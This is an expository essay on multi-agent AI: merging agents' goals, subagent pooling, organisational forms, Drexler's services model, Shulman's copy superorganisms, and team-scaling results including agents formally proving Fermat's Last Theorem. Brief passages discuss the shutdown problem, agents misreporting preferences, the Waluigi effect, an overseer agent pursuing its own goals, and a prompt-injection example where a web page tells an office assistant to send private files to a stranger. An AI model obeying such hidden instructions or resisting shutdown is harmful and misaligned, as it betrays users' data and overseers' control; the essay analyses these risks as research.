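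The agreement has to be binding. Once the coin has selected X, member 2 gets 0 instead of the 1 the status quo offered, and would want its veto back. Maximising the merged utility function doesn't require respecting the toss either. An agent that maximises the average rates X, Y and the coin toss equally, so it could pick X every time without tossing. The fairness comes from the agreement, so something outside the utility function has to enforce it.

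Software agents may have better ways to enforce contracts than people do. Two agents could jointly build a successor, check its code as they go, and then hand over their resources to it. This would work well for programs with an explicit, readable utility function. It's much harder for language-model agents, because nobody can yet confidently determine a network's goals from its weights.

The members must also be able to compare the prospects. Member 1 has to judge that an even chance of 3 is worth more than a certain 1. An agent under orders never to release software without a security review may have no way to make such a trade-off, because its principal didn't give it one. If John and David expect different offers, there may also be no pair of probabilities that both find attractive. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this and suggest that bets or insurance might solve the problem.

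They also point out another oddity in their model, which is that the members think ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade. Members who thought ahead while trading might not need the contract. Suppose John and David have mushroom and know that they will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni. They could look at all the outcomes within reach, rule out any that both like less than another, and pick freely from the rest. This excludes mushroom, because both prefer pepperoni and can reach it, so they accept the anchovy. They may then keep it or trade it for pepperoni. They miss no gain that both want, and they still have no fixed preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

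Each choice under this rule restricts the next ones, so the agent's missing preferences may fill in over one run of trades. Even then, the agent might not choose the same way in a new situation, whereas a single maximiser with strict preferences would.

Completing an agent's preferences may not help it if it can't see ahead. An agent might have to choose between A and B without knowing what comes next. Half the time, choosing B would lead to an offer of an improved A, and the other half, choosing A would lead to an offer of an improved B. The agent misses an improvement half the time whether it always picks A, always picks B or tosses a coin. If one case were more common, a designer who knew this could improve the odds by fixing the agent's choice. So the pressure to merge depends on what the environment offers and on whether someone with foresight is designing the agents.

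*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proposes training artificial agents to have incomplete preferences so that people can shut them down. An agent with no preference between running for a short time and a long time has no reason to spend resources influencing which happens. If Wentworth and Lorell are right that agents tend to fill in gaps in their preferences, self-improvement could undo this training. The case against their view is good enough that the proposal remains viable in principle. However, the fact that a forward-looking rule avoids losses in theory is no evidence that training will produce an agent that follows it.

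### Members who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's formula requires agreement about probabilities, and real teams often disagree. Critch worked out what a machine should do if two players with different beliefs build it to act for both of them. A Pareto-optimal policy must choose, after each series of observations *o*, the action *a* that maximises

*w*₁ · P₁(*o*) · E₁[U₁ | *o*, *a*] + *w*₂ · P₂(*o*) · E₂[U₂ | *o*, *a*]

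Here P₁(*o*) is the probability that player 1 assigned in advance to the machine's observations so far, given its actions, and E₁ is an expectation under player 1's beliefs. The machine evaluates each player's interests using that player's own beliefs, and gives more weight to the interests of whoever predicted the observations better.

Suppose two agents, Ada and Ben, share a machine that tests software, and start with equal weights. Ada thinks each test has an 80% chance of passing, and Ben thinks 40%. One test passes and the next fails.

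| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability assigned to a pass | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Weight after the pass | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Probability assigned to a failure | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Weight after the pass and the failure | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Each new weight is the old one multiplied by the probability that the agent assigned to the result, then rescaled so that the two weights add up to 1. After the pass, for example, Ada's weight is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and Ben's is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which rescale to two thirds and one third.

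The machine can now either add a feature or repair old code. By their own estimates, the feature is worth 10 to Ada and 2 to Ben, and the repair is worth 3 to Ada and 8 to Ben. After the first test, the machine would have added the feature, which scored 7.3 against 4.7 for the repair. After the second test, it repairs the code, which scores 6.0 against 5.2 for the feature.

A player who predicts better gains more influence over the goals. Critch explains this by saying that the players are betting. In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to each of them and half a cake is worth 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is better than half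 a cake. No machine with fixed weights can give both players an expected value this high. With equal weights, for instance, it always cuts the cake in half.

After the robot looks at the cake, one party gets 30 and the other gets nothing. The bet appealed to both only because they disagreed, and the loser now has a strong reason to back out. So Critch's policy needs enforcement at least as much as the coin toss does.

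Ada and Ben's machine follows a policy that both agents chose at the beginning, but its priorities change with the test results, so an observer might think that its goals had drifted. Critch proves that a single agent would choose the same policy if it were unsure which of two worlds it was in, each with its own laws and its own goal to pursue. The pair therefore acts as one agent, but not one that maximises a fixed weighted sum of its members' utilities.

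Critch assumed that the players know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, Ada might know that Ben had run these tests before and want to learn from Ben before betting. The players may also misreport their beliefs or exaggerate what they could get elsewhere. If their beliefs are the same, the weights never change and the result is Harsanyi's formula. Copies of one language model probably start with nearly the same beliefs and diverge as they read different files.

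### Coalitions that do not merge

Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, doubts that merging into one maximiser is the right ideal. In *coalitional agency*, an agent is a coalition of subagents that cooperate and compete, and the subagents may be coalitions too. Ngo hopes for a scale-free theory, one that describes a mind, a company and a country in the same terms.

The main difficulty with merging is that an agent can gain by misreporting its preferences. Suppose two agents divide 100 hours of daytime computing and 100 hours of night-time computing. The first values a daytime hour at 2 and a night-time hour at 1, and the second values them the other way round. Maximising the equally weighted sum of their values gives each agent the 100 hours it prefers, which are worth 200 to it. But if the second agent claims to value every hour at 3, the same rule gives it all 200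 hours.

The agents could instead divide the hours the way children share a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses. The first agent, knowing nothing about the second, can put half of each kind of hour in each bundle. Each agent then gets 150, which is less than 200, but neither has to believe anything the other says. Ngo's approach favours procedures like this, in which each member does best by taking part honestly. Such procedures also work for decisions that nobody foresaw, since the agents can cut and choose again when a new kind of resource appears.

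The missing 50 units are a reason to merge if the agents can easily find out each other's real values, because a self-improving system would then remove that waste. If they can't, accepting the loss means they don't have to trust each other, and countries accept similar losses by having elections and separate courts. An agent that handed full control to its partner would also have no way to object if the partner later stopped taking its interests into account.

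Ngo's view also has gaps. *Coalitional agency* acknowledges that it assumes subagents with situational awareness, that is, some understanding of what they are and where they are. This is speculative, since people still dispute how far whole AI systems have it. The scale-free theory Ngo hopes for would treat every level alike, so it may miss differences in how agents come about. The cells of an animal live or die together, so evolution strongly favours cooperation among them, while neighbours in a village can prosper at each other's expense. Language models are more like the neighbours in this respect, because they have mostly been trained as individuals.

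### Subagents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) give the most developed mathematics for such a view in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, published in 2026 by the machine-learning conference ICML. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the next word a language model might write. An agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, so it prefers the outcomes it makes more likely. They chose the logarithm because language models are trained to maximise the log-probability of text.

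Subagents P₁ to Pₙ combine into a larger agent P by logarithmic pooling:

P(*o*) = P₁(*o*)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(*o*)^βₙ / Z

The weights β add up to 1, and Z rescales the result so that the probabilities also add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of the subagents' utilities. This is Harsanyi's formula again, except that the larger agent picks better outcomes more often instead of always picking the best. The larger agent is also the same kind of object as its subagents, which is one of the things Kulveit wanted from a theory of agents made of agents.

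Lee and colleagues then ask when every subagent gains by joining. A subagent gains if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own. Suppose a model can give a standard answer, a long one or a terse one. One subagent assigns these 90%, 9% and 1%, and another assigns them 90%, 1% and 9%. With equal weights, the pool assigns 93.75% to the standard answer and 3.125% to each of the others. Each subagent's expected log-score rises from −0.358 to −0.318, because the pool assigns more probability than either subagent does to the answer they both rank highest.

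If there are only two possible outcomes, two subagents can't both gain from pooling their probabilities. Suppose one gives "yes" a probability of 90% and the other 60%. The equally weighted pool gives it about 79%, so the second gains and the first loses. The pooled probability always lies between the two, so it can't give both subagents more of what they favour. With three or more outcomes, Lee and colleagues prove that there can be groups of any size in which every member gains.

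Mutual gain is also impossible under linear pooling, which averages the probabilities. In the example with three answers, averaging would lower each subagent's score to −0.445. Lee and colleagues liken linear pooling to choosing a dictator at random. This is the same rule under which the simulated countries stopped behaving like agents.

Some of their results show limits to what merging can achieve. For some sets of subagents, at least one loses by merging, whatever positive weights they use. A subagent that gains by joining may also have parts that lose. Lee and colleagues give the example of a person who fits well into a productive group, but whose wish to sleep conflicts with the group's aims. Agreement among the members of a collective therefore doesn't guarantee agreement within each member, and a system that could redesign itself might still have parts that would gain by breaking away.

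Lee and colleagues also apply the framework to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to be helpful can make it easier to bring out the opposite character. They prove that an opposed component must gain weight if training gives more weight to a helpful component, the other components on the helpful side keep their weight, and the model's overall behaviour has to stay close to what it was. This follows almost directly from the limit on overall change, and it needn't hold when training is free to change the model a lot. They also calculate that, for small changes of the same size, bringing out the hostile component and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening the helpful one alone. They didn't test this on a trained model.

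The framework can't by itself identify a model's subagents. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of different subagents. The model with three answers could consist of the two subagents above, two quite different ones, or ten, and it would write the same text in each case. Lee and colleagues accept that the components in their proofs need not match any circuit or persona in a real network.

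## Command, exchange, shared records and copies: the forms an AI organisation can take

Agents can work together without merging their goals, but they need some way to divide the work, pass on information and settle disagreements. For example, ten agents translating a 400-page car manual into Spanish have to decide who translates which pages and whether to use "coche" or "carro" for "car". A group can do all this through command, exchange, a shared record or copying, and real systems often mix these.

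### Four ways to organise the work

Under command, a lead agent assigns chapters to the other translators, reads what they send back and decides that everyone will use "coche". Reports go up to the lead agent and instructions come down. The translators don't have to talk to one another, and the lead agent settles disputes.

Under exchange, agents take on work through bids, prices or contracts. In 1980 the computer scientist Reid Smith described an early version, the contract net protocol. An agent with a task announces it, the agents that could do it send bids, and the first agent awards the contract to the best bidder. Bidders need not mention money, and one might just report that it already has a dictionary of car parts. The winner can split its task and announce the pieces in turn, so an agent can be a contractor on one job and a manager on another.

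Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed a full market inside the computer in *Markets and Computation* (1988), and called such systems "agoric", after the Greek word for a marketplace. The owners of processor time and storage charge programs for using these resources. Each program passes its costs on to whoever it serves, perhaps with a royalty, and the final user pays the total. A translation program, for example, needs very little information about the rest of the system. It translates a page if it can sell the translation for 5 cents and the computing costs 3. If demand elsewhere raises the cost to 6 cents, it stops, which frees the processor for work that others value more.

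Prices also settle competing claims to a resource. Drexler and Miller (1988), in *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, allocate processor time by auction and storage by negotiation. Their scheme can remove abandoned programs that an ordinary clean-up would miss, such as two programs on different companies' computers that refer only to each other, so that each appears to be in use. Since nobody else pays for either program, both lose their storage. Disputes about the quality of work depend on the contract, and software can prevent some breaches that a court could only punish. For example, a program can hold the payment until all 400 pages have arrived.

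A shared record is a common store that every agent reads and writes. In the blackboard systems of the 1970s, specialist programs worked on one problem through such a store. The best known, Hearsay-II at Carnegie Mellon University, recognised spoken sentences. Some of its programs posted guesses about syllables, others combined syllables into possible words, and others looked for words that made a plausible phrase. Each program could use a guess regardless of which program had posted it. Shared databases and code repositories now serve the same purpose. The ten translators could keep their pages and a glossary in one repository, and each could take any chapter that nobody had claimed. The first agent to need a word for "car" would add it to the glossary, and the others would use it.

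A shared record needs a rule for conflicting entries. Suppose a shop's database lists ten phones in stock. Two sales agents read the number at the same moment, each sells a phone, and each writes "9", although only eight are left. Miller and Drexler describe such bugs spreading as programs grew, because one part would change shared data in ways another part did not expect. Programmers responded by giving each part data that no other part could change directly, which Miller and Drexler compare to property rights. A repository can flag two edits to the same line, but an agent or a person still has to choose between them.

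A group of near-identical copies starts with the same skills and knowledge. Any copy can take any page, so handing out page numbers can be enough to divide the work. At first the copies need to communicate little, because each can predict what the others know. But they will probably all write "coche", even if that is the wrong word for the customer. As they work on different chapters they learn different things, and then they need command, exchange or a shared record to coordinate. They can settle a disagreement by voting, or their owner can delete the copies that have diverged and start again from the saved original.

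### Counting the links

If every agent in a group of *n* can talk to every other, the group has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, because each agent has *n* − 1 links and each link is shared by two agents. In a tree, every agent except the one at the top has one link to the agent above it, so the tree has *n* − 1 links.

| Arrangement | Links, 10 agents | Links, 1,000 agents | Most steps between two agents |
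|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone talks to everyone | 45 | 499,500 | 1 |
| One lead agent over all the others | 9 | 999 | 2 |
| Everyone uses one shared record | 10 | 1,000 | 2 |

The tree removes almost all the links, but the lead agent becomes a bottleneck. If it spends one minute on each report, 999 reports take more than sixteen hours. Adding middle managers, each with ten agents under it, shortens this delay. A lead agent, 10 senior managers, 100 junior managers and 1,000 workers form a tree of 1,111 agents. Each manager needs ten minutes for its reports, and information from every worker can reach the lead agent in half an hour.

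The drawback is that messages lose detail on the way. A message between workers in distant branches now passes through five other agents, and if each passes on 90% of what matters, about 59% arrives. Minsky's point about managers who work from summaries applies again at every level. If one senior manager fails, the 110 agents below it also lose contact with the rest of the organisation, whereas in a group where everyone talks to everyone, one agent's failure cuts off nobody else. And a worker who suspects that a manager is passing on false reports has no other channel for checking them.

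A shared record avoids the chain of summaries, since any agent can read what any other wrote. But if 1,000 agents each add a page an hour, an agent would have to read 1,000 pages an hour to keep up with everything. In practice each agent must search for what it needs, and it may miss an important page.

### Why firms exist

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets coordinate production so well. A restaurant owner could hold an auction among the cooks each time a customer orders soup, but instead tells one of them to make it. Coase answered that using a market has costs. According to Miller and Drexler, buyers and sellers have to advertise, negotiate, keep accounts and find reasons to trust each other. Inside a firm, an instruction replaces most of this work.

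The same comparison works for software agents. Suppose an auction takes ten seconds of computing time and finds an agent that does the job in 20% less time than the one a lead agent would have picked. For a twenty-second job, the auction takes ten seconds to save four. For a one-hour job, it saves twelve minutes. The two methods take the same total time for a fifty-second job.

Miller and Drexler drew similar lines. For very small tasks, even keeping accounts uses more resources than it saves. For medium-sized tasks, accounts help a planner, but negotiation still uses too many resources. Only large tasks justify a market. They therefore expected "islands of central direction in a sea of trade", with competition setting the size of the islands.

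Knowledge matters as well as size, because whoever gives the orders has to know enough to give good ones. Miller and Drexler borrowed the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that knowledge of particular circumstances is scattered among many people, and that prices let them act on it without reporting it to a planner. A translation agent may know that chapter 7 will take three times as long as it looks. In a market it can raise its bid without explaining why, but a lead agent has to learn the reason or it will make a bad plan. So command should beat exchange where tasks are small and frequent and the lead agent can easily find out what it needs. Exchange becomes more attractive when the work is large or when the agents serve different principals, who have no reason to obey one another.

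Copying changes the cost of hiring. A company that needs fifty tax accountants for one month would have to recruit and train them, so it usually buys the service from an accountancy firm. The owner of a good tax agent can start fifty copies almost at once and stop them when the month ends. This makes it easier for a company to keep the work inside, under command, but it also lets a single supplier serve every company in the country through exchange. Which form the work takes depends largely on who has the right to make the copies.

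Agents are easier to check when their memories can be read. An employer can't read an employee's memory, but a lead agent can read a subagent's log and give it to a replacement that carries on from the same point. This helps less with trust, because a log contains only what the agent recorded, which may not reveal its goals. Agents that serve different principals also have good reasons to keep their memories private. The student's agent would lose its bargaining position if the dealer's agent could see the highest price the student would pay for the car. Open memory therefore makes firms easier to run but helps much less with trade between them.

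Other changes favour trade. Software agents can haggle in milliseconds, and programs can enforce some contracts automatically. A lead agent's attention also stays scarce even when it can read every subagent's memory, since 1,000 subagents each writing 10,000 words a day would give it ten million words to read. It's hard to tell from this whether AI firms will be larger or smaller than human ones. But a self-improving collective will probably keep changing its form, because each time copying, checking or haggling gets easier, the set of tasks better handled by orders than by trade changes.

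### Bostrom's collective superintelligence

Theorists disagree about which of these forms the most advanced systems will take. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the broadest category, collective superintelligence, as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many very general fields. He contrasts it with a speed superintelligence, which thinks as a person does but much faster, and a quality superintelligence, which thinks better. A firm with a thousand excellent engineers does not qualify, because existing organisations can match it. A collective can become superintelligent by adding members or organising them better.

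The main objection is that some problems can't be divided. Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of Marcel Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. Adding members helps most when they can work on separate pieces and check each piece separately. The agents that produced the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had this advantage, because a proof checker can verify each step without reading the rest. A novel can't be checked in pieces like this, because a change in chapter 2 may spoil chapter 30.

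Bostrom replies that a collective can become so tightly integrated that it is in effect one large mind, which could keep track of the whole novel. He adds that a collective that is good at research could design a better individual mind and give it the problems that can't be divided. Both replies are plausible for AI collectives, whose members can share memory and build successors. They also show that the category includes very different forms of organisation. A tightly commanded team and a worldwide market could both qualify, even though the market might have no common goal.

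### Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI will reach superhuman ability as a growing set of services, each of which performs a bounded task with bounded resources. A superb translation system, his model example, might draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it only turns one text into another and then stops. The task gives it no reason to acquire money or to protect itself from being switched off.

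Some of the services develop new ones. If a hospital wants a system that schedules operations, one service interprets the request, another suggests designs, and others build the system, test it and monitor its performance. The improved tools then help to build the next system. AI technology can improve itself in this way without any single system rewriting its own code. Drexler points to self-driving cars, where a central development system can learn from millions of miles of driving a day while the software in each car only has to drive.

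Drexler calls the set of all these services Comprehensive AI Services and denies that it must act as one agent. Services can compete for a job or criticise each other's proposals. A client who distrusts one service can consult its rival, which would be impossible if the two were one agent. These are good reasons to think that a set of services need not maximise a single utility function, but it still could, and Drexler says the unintended emergence of agent-like behaviour is a real risk.

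Drexler also argues that there is little reason to build a single general agent, since the services could do everything it would do. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition will instead favour agents over "tool AIs", which give advice and leave the action to people. If a person accounts for half the time that a trading system takes over each decision, making the program infinitely fast would only double the system's speed, so the owner can gain more by removing the person. Agents should also learn better than tools. An agent that looks for new drugs can choose the most informative experiment, while a tool only analyses the data it receives. And an agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so it should do at least as well as a tool if it can learn when not to act.

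This argument is a strong objection to passive tools, but Drexler's services can include agents, as long as their tasks are limited. For example, an agent that chooses experiments for one drug company can have a fixed budget and a deadline. Drexler also separates tactical decisions from strategic ones. A missile defence system may have to fire before anyone has time to deliberate, but a government deciding whether to go to war has time to compare advice from several systems, and much more to lose by handing over the decision.

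Ngo's objection, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), is harder to answer. More powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo's example is writing the essay itself, which required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that kept changing as the writing went on. It is unclear how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. An overseer would also have to choose and combine the services for each new task, which would require broad knowledge of the world and the ability to carry out long plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them.

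Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, which leaves open whether such an overseer could compete. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, propose a similar system, with several independent lead agents that check each other and may otherwise only route tasks, and a human who decides where safety depends on the choice. They give the example of an office assistant, which becomes dangerous if it can read private files, read untrusted web pages and send messages, because a web page could contain hidden instructions to send the files to a stranger. The attack becomes much harder if no agent has all three powers and the agents pass only restricted kinds of data to each other. Hyland and colleagues accept that such a system has less general ability for the same amount of computing. They think the trade-off is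 worthwhile, though owners under heavy competition may not.

Events since 2019 have partly matched what Drexler expected. Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as many interacting services. But Drexler expected specialised services to come from specialised systems, and today a single language model can translate a contract, write a program and plan a holiday. That weakens the claim that a general agent would be much harder to build than a set of services. The case for bounded roles still holds, because an owner can give a general model a narrow job and few tools. Drexler still maintains, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, that intelligence is "a resource, not an entity", and that people can steer it through structured workflows.

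### Superorganisms of copies

Carl Shulman's forecast in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) starts from the copying of emulated minds, which are software models of human brains accurate enough to do a person's work. A superorganism is a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. In a 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman made the same argument about intelligent programs in general.

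The advantage comes from being able to delete copies. An owner could save an emulation when it is rested and interested, the state in which people work best, and run a fresh copy for each short task. Deleting that copy afterwards would free the computer for the next one. If a worker completes ten forms an hour at best but averages four over a day that includes tiredness and sleep, this method multiplies output by two and a half. An owner could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best pupil as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Members of a superorganism would consent to this, though emulations that cared about their own survival would resist.

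Deletion would also keep the members' goals the same. The owner could test one saved version exhaustively for loyalty, copy it a billion times, and replace each copy before experience changed its values. Such copies could staff a police force or an army without ideological drift. Two countries that distrusted each other could send out joint inspection teams, with copies from each side watching the other, and then return the inspectors to their saved state so that they brought no secrets home. Shulman thought these methods could eventually join many superorganisms into a single world authority, which might prevent ruinous competition or make a tyranny permanent.

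Competition would spread the arrangement. If owners can copy workers freely, they will do so until wages barely cover the rent of the hardware. A slightly more productive lineage can then outbid the others for computers, and emulations that insist on surviving can no longer afford to run. Countries that banned the practice would fall behind those that allowed it. A superorganism might even start a war that destroyed 90% of its members, since it could replace them.

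In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson answers that shared values take a lot of resources to maintain and aren't needed for most of the gains. Property rights and trade have long kept farming organised, even though farmers who could not grow enough food faced starvation. An emulation could agree before its creation to begin with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its computer. Hanson also doubts that values are stored in a small file that one can copy unchanged into every part of a large system. Parts that adapt to different circumstances may develop different values, and finding and correcting the differences could take a great deal of work.

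Hanson sees another drawback to relying on short-lived copies of one original. Copies that take on different jobs learn different things, and it may be impossible to merge them back into one mind. The best all-round copy may then be worse at law than a copy that has practised law for years, and worse at accounting than one that has kept accounts. Hanson accepts that workers trained for the same range of tasks would often be copies of one another and would find it a little easier to cooperate. But Hanson rejects the conclusion that they would form a superorganism spanning a civilisation, because human groups and animal species share values much less at large scales than at small ones.

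AI developers can combine the experience of separate copies without merging their minds, by collecting the records of many agents and training the next version on all of them, as Drexler's car makers do. This only partly answers the point about merging, because one training run may still fail to produce a model that matches all the specialists. Hanson's point about contracts is strongest where an enforcement system already exists, because using it among copies adds little cost. It is weaker for agents that can move between countries faster than a court can act.

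Language-model agents already resemble Shulman's brief copies in that operators routinely start a fresh copy for a task and end it afterwards, without needing its consent. But a fresh copy lacks what the last one learned, so operators let agents leave notes for later copies. A copy that has read a thousand pages of these notes starts its task in a different state from the one its owner tested.

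## When many agents do better than one

Someone with an AI agent that prepares tax returns well can run a thousand copies of it and finish a thousand returns in the time one takes. It's harder to finish a single job a thousand times faster, because some parts of the job have to wait for others. Suppose one agent would need 90 hours to search the archives for a town's history and 10 hours to write the book. Any number of agents can share the searching, but one agent has to do the writing afterwards. Ten agents finish in 19 hours. A thousand agents finish the searching in about five minutes, but the whole job still takes just over ten hours.

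In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out the same limit for parallel computers, and *Amdahl's law for AI agents* applies the formula to agents. If *s* is the serial share of the work, meaning the part that has to happen in sequence, and *n* agents divide the rest evenly,

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

| Serial share | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
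| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |

If 10% of the work must be done in sequence, 1,000 agents are only 8% faster than 100. Cutting that share to 1% makes the 1,000 agents about nine times faster, so reorganising the work can speed up a large team more than adding agents.

In most projects, steps throughout the work have to wait for earlier ones. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) represents a task as a graph of steps, where each step can start only after the steps it builds on are finished. People building a house can't put up the walls before the foundations or the roof before the walls, but they can build the garden wall at any time. The longest chain of dependent steps sets the shortest possible time for the task, however many workers there are.

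The formula is also optimistic because it leaves out the extra work that comes from dividing a task. Agents have to read each other's messages, and they sometimes do the same thing twice. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated this extra work in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that a team of four agents used about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance. Each agent therefore used half as many tokens as the single agent, so the team could in theory finish in half the time. Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents helps only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. If that rate held for larger teams, 100 agents would match one agent given 9 to 25 times as many tokens, and 1,000 agents would match one given 27 to 125 times as many.

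Some teams are most efficient at a small size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in web-development tasks, tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members, then rose. An owner who cares more about speed than efficiency might still want a larger team.

### A thousand agents and one theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long. A formal proof spells out every step in a programming language such as Lean, so that a computer can check it. Once a lemma (a smaller result used to prove the theorem) passes this check, every other agent can build on it.

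*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes the two runs in which Anthropic's agents have written a formal proof of the theorem.

| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Direction | a researcher | one lead agent |
| Shared record | a platform made for formal mathematics | an ordinary database and code repository |
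| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 1.9 million |

In the November run, one lead agent was told to split the problem and give the parts to 999 helpers. The helpers were told to expect work from the lead and to ask it if a task was unclear. The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. No person steered them, but the software reminded the lead 19 times how much time remained and encouraged it to keep going.

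The agents also started with a lot of help. They received a list of 60 statements to prove (the theorem itself and 59 milestones leading to it), each with a one-line description. They also got the definitions used in the statements, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 lemmas that the September team had already proved. Choosing the milestones is probably one of the hardest parts of such a project to divide among 1,000 agents, since most of them can't start until somebody has decided what to prove. In the formula's terms, the list removed some of the serial work before timing began.

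The second run was about nine times faster than the first. The two runs don't show how much of the speedup came from the larger team, because the model, the tools and the starting material also changed. The larger team wrote a third as many tokens, so its speed didn't come from extra output. 1,000 agents working for 28.7 hours add up to more than three years of work for one agent, although a single agent could have skipped the coordination.

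A good shared record seems to have mattered in both runs. Early attempts at the September proof failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The researchers then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so agents can find which unproved ones are ready to work on. The November agents kept such a record with general tools, but they needed separate virtual machines because a single shared machine had run out of memory, disk space or processing power in more than half of the trials with 100 agents.

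### Searching for flaws and building a game

Agents can also divide searching easily. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They all had the same instructions and shared a forum, where they reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents and assigned each a part of the code to search.

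With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. But Anthropic had told the independent agents to look in the core code, and roughly half of the flaws the coordinating agents found were outside it. Counting only flaws in the core code, the coordinating agents found about five per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable.

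Much of the team's advantage therefore came from being free to choose where to search. The forum may well have helped too, because the agents in the team built tools for themselves and learned to specialise, but measuring how much it helped would require a comparison with independent agents that had the same freedom. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so an owner who wants to find as many as possible has a reason to use both. The choice of model also made a large difference, and a coordinating team that ran on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

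When agents search for flaws, one that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the others' search, but in most software projects one agent's mistake can stop another's code from working. Anthropic tested this by asking teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a browser. Each team had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. Anthropic told some teams simply to work together and gave others a list of roles such as programming, artistic direction and testing. In a third group, one agent was chief executive and the rest had to accept its assignments.

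These instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran at the wrong speed for people, and their interfaces made no sense to players. But this is weak evidence about hierarchy, because if the models lacked the taste to make a good game, as Anthropic suggests, no way of organising them would have produced one.

The teams differed more in how they handled shared code. Agents submit proposed changes to the game, and the team either merges each one into the main version or leaves it out. Anthropic measured how many proposals the teams merged and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents. If an agent wrote 80 lines of a 100-line file, the sharing score for that file is 20%.

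Teams of 80 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 proposals but merged few of them, because the proposals often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals, but they avoided conflicts by hardly sharing any work, and the typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high merge rate with a fairly high degree of sharing. Judged only by the number of merged proposals, they would have looked similar to the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents, who mostly worked alone.

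Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected that people would need to design teams of agents as carefully as they design companies. Mollick (2026), in *The Dot and the Swarm*, now thinks AI can learn to organise work by itself. The November proof and Sonnet 5's results fit that view. But for the proof, people still supplied the hierarchy and the milestones, and the agents had a checker to test whether each piece was right.

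### Which tasks gain from a team

Comparisons like these are hard to interpret when the team also uses more computing than the single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with teams of up to four agents on the same computing budget. It tested 260 combinations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks.

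The teams were structured in four ways. In the first, agents worked without contact and a program joined their answers. In the second, a lead agent directed the others. In the third, the agents discussed the task as equals. The fourth combined a lead agent with some discussion between equals. The table shows the single agent's average score and the relative change under the first two structures.

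| Task | Single agent | Separate agents | With a lead agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Work at a command line | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

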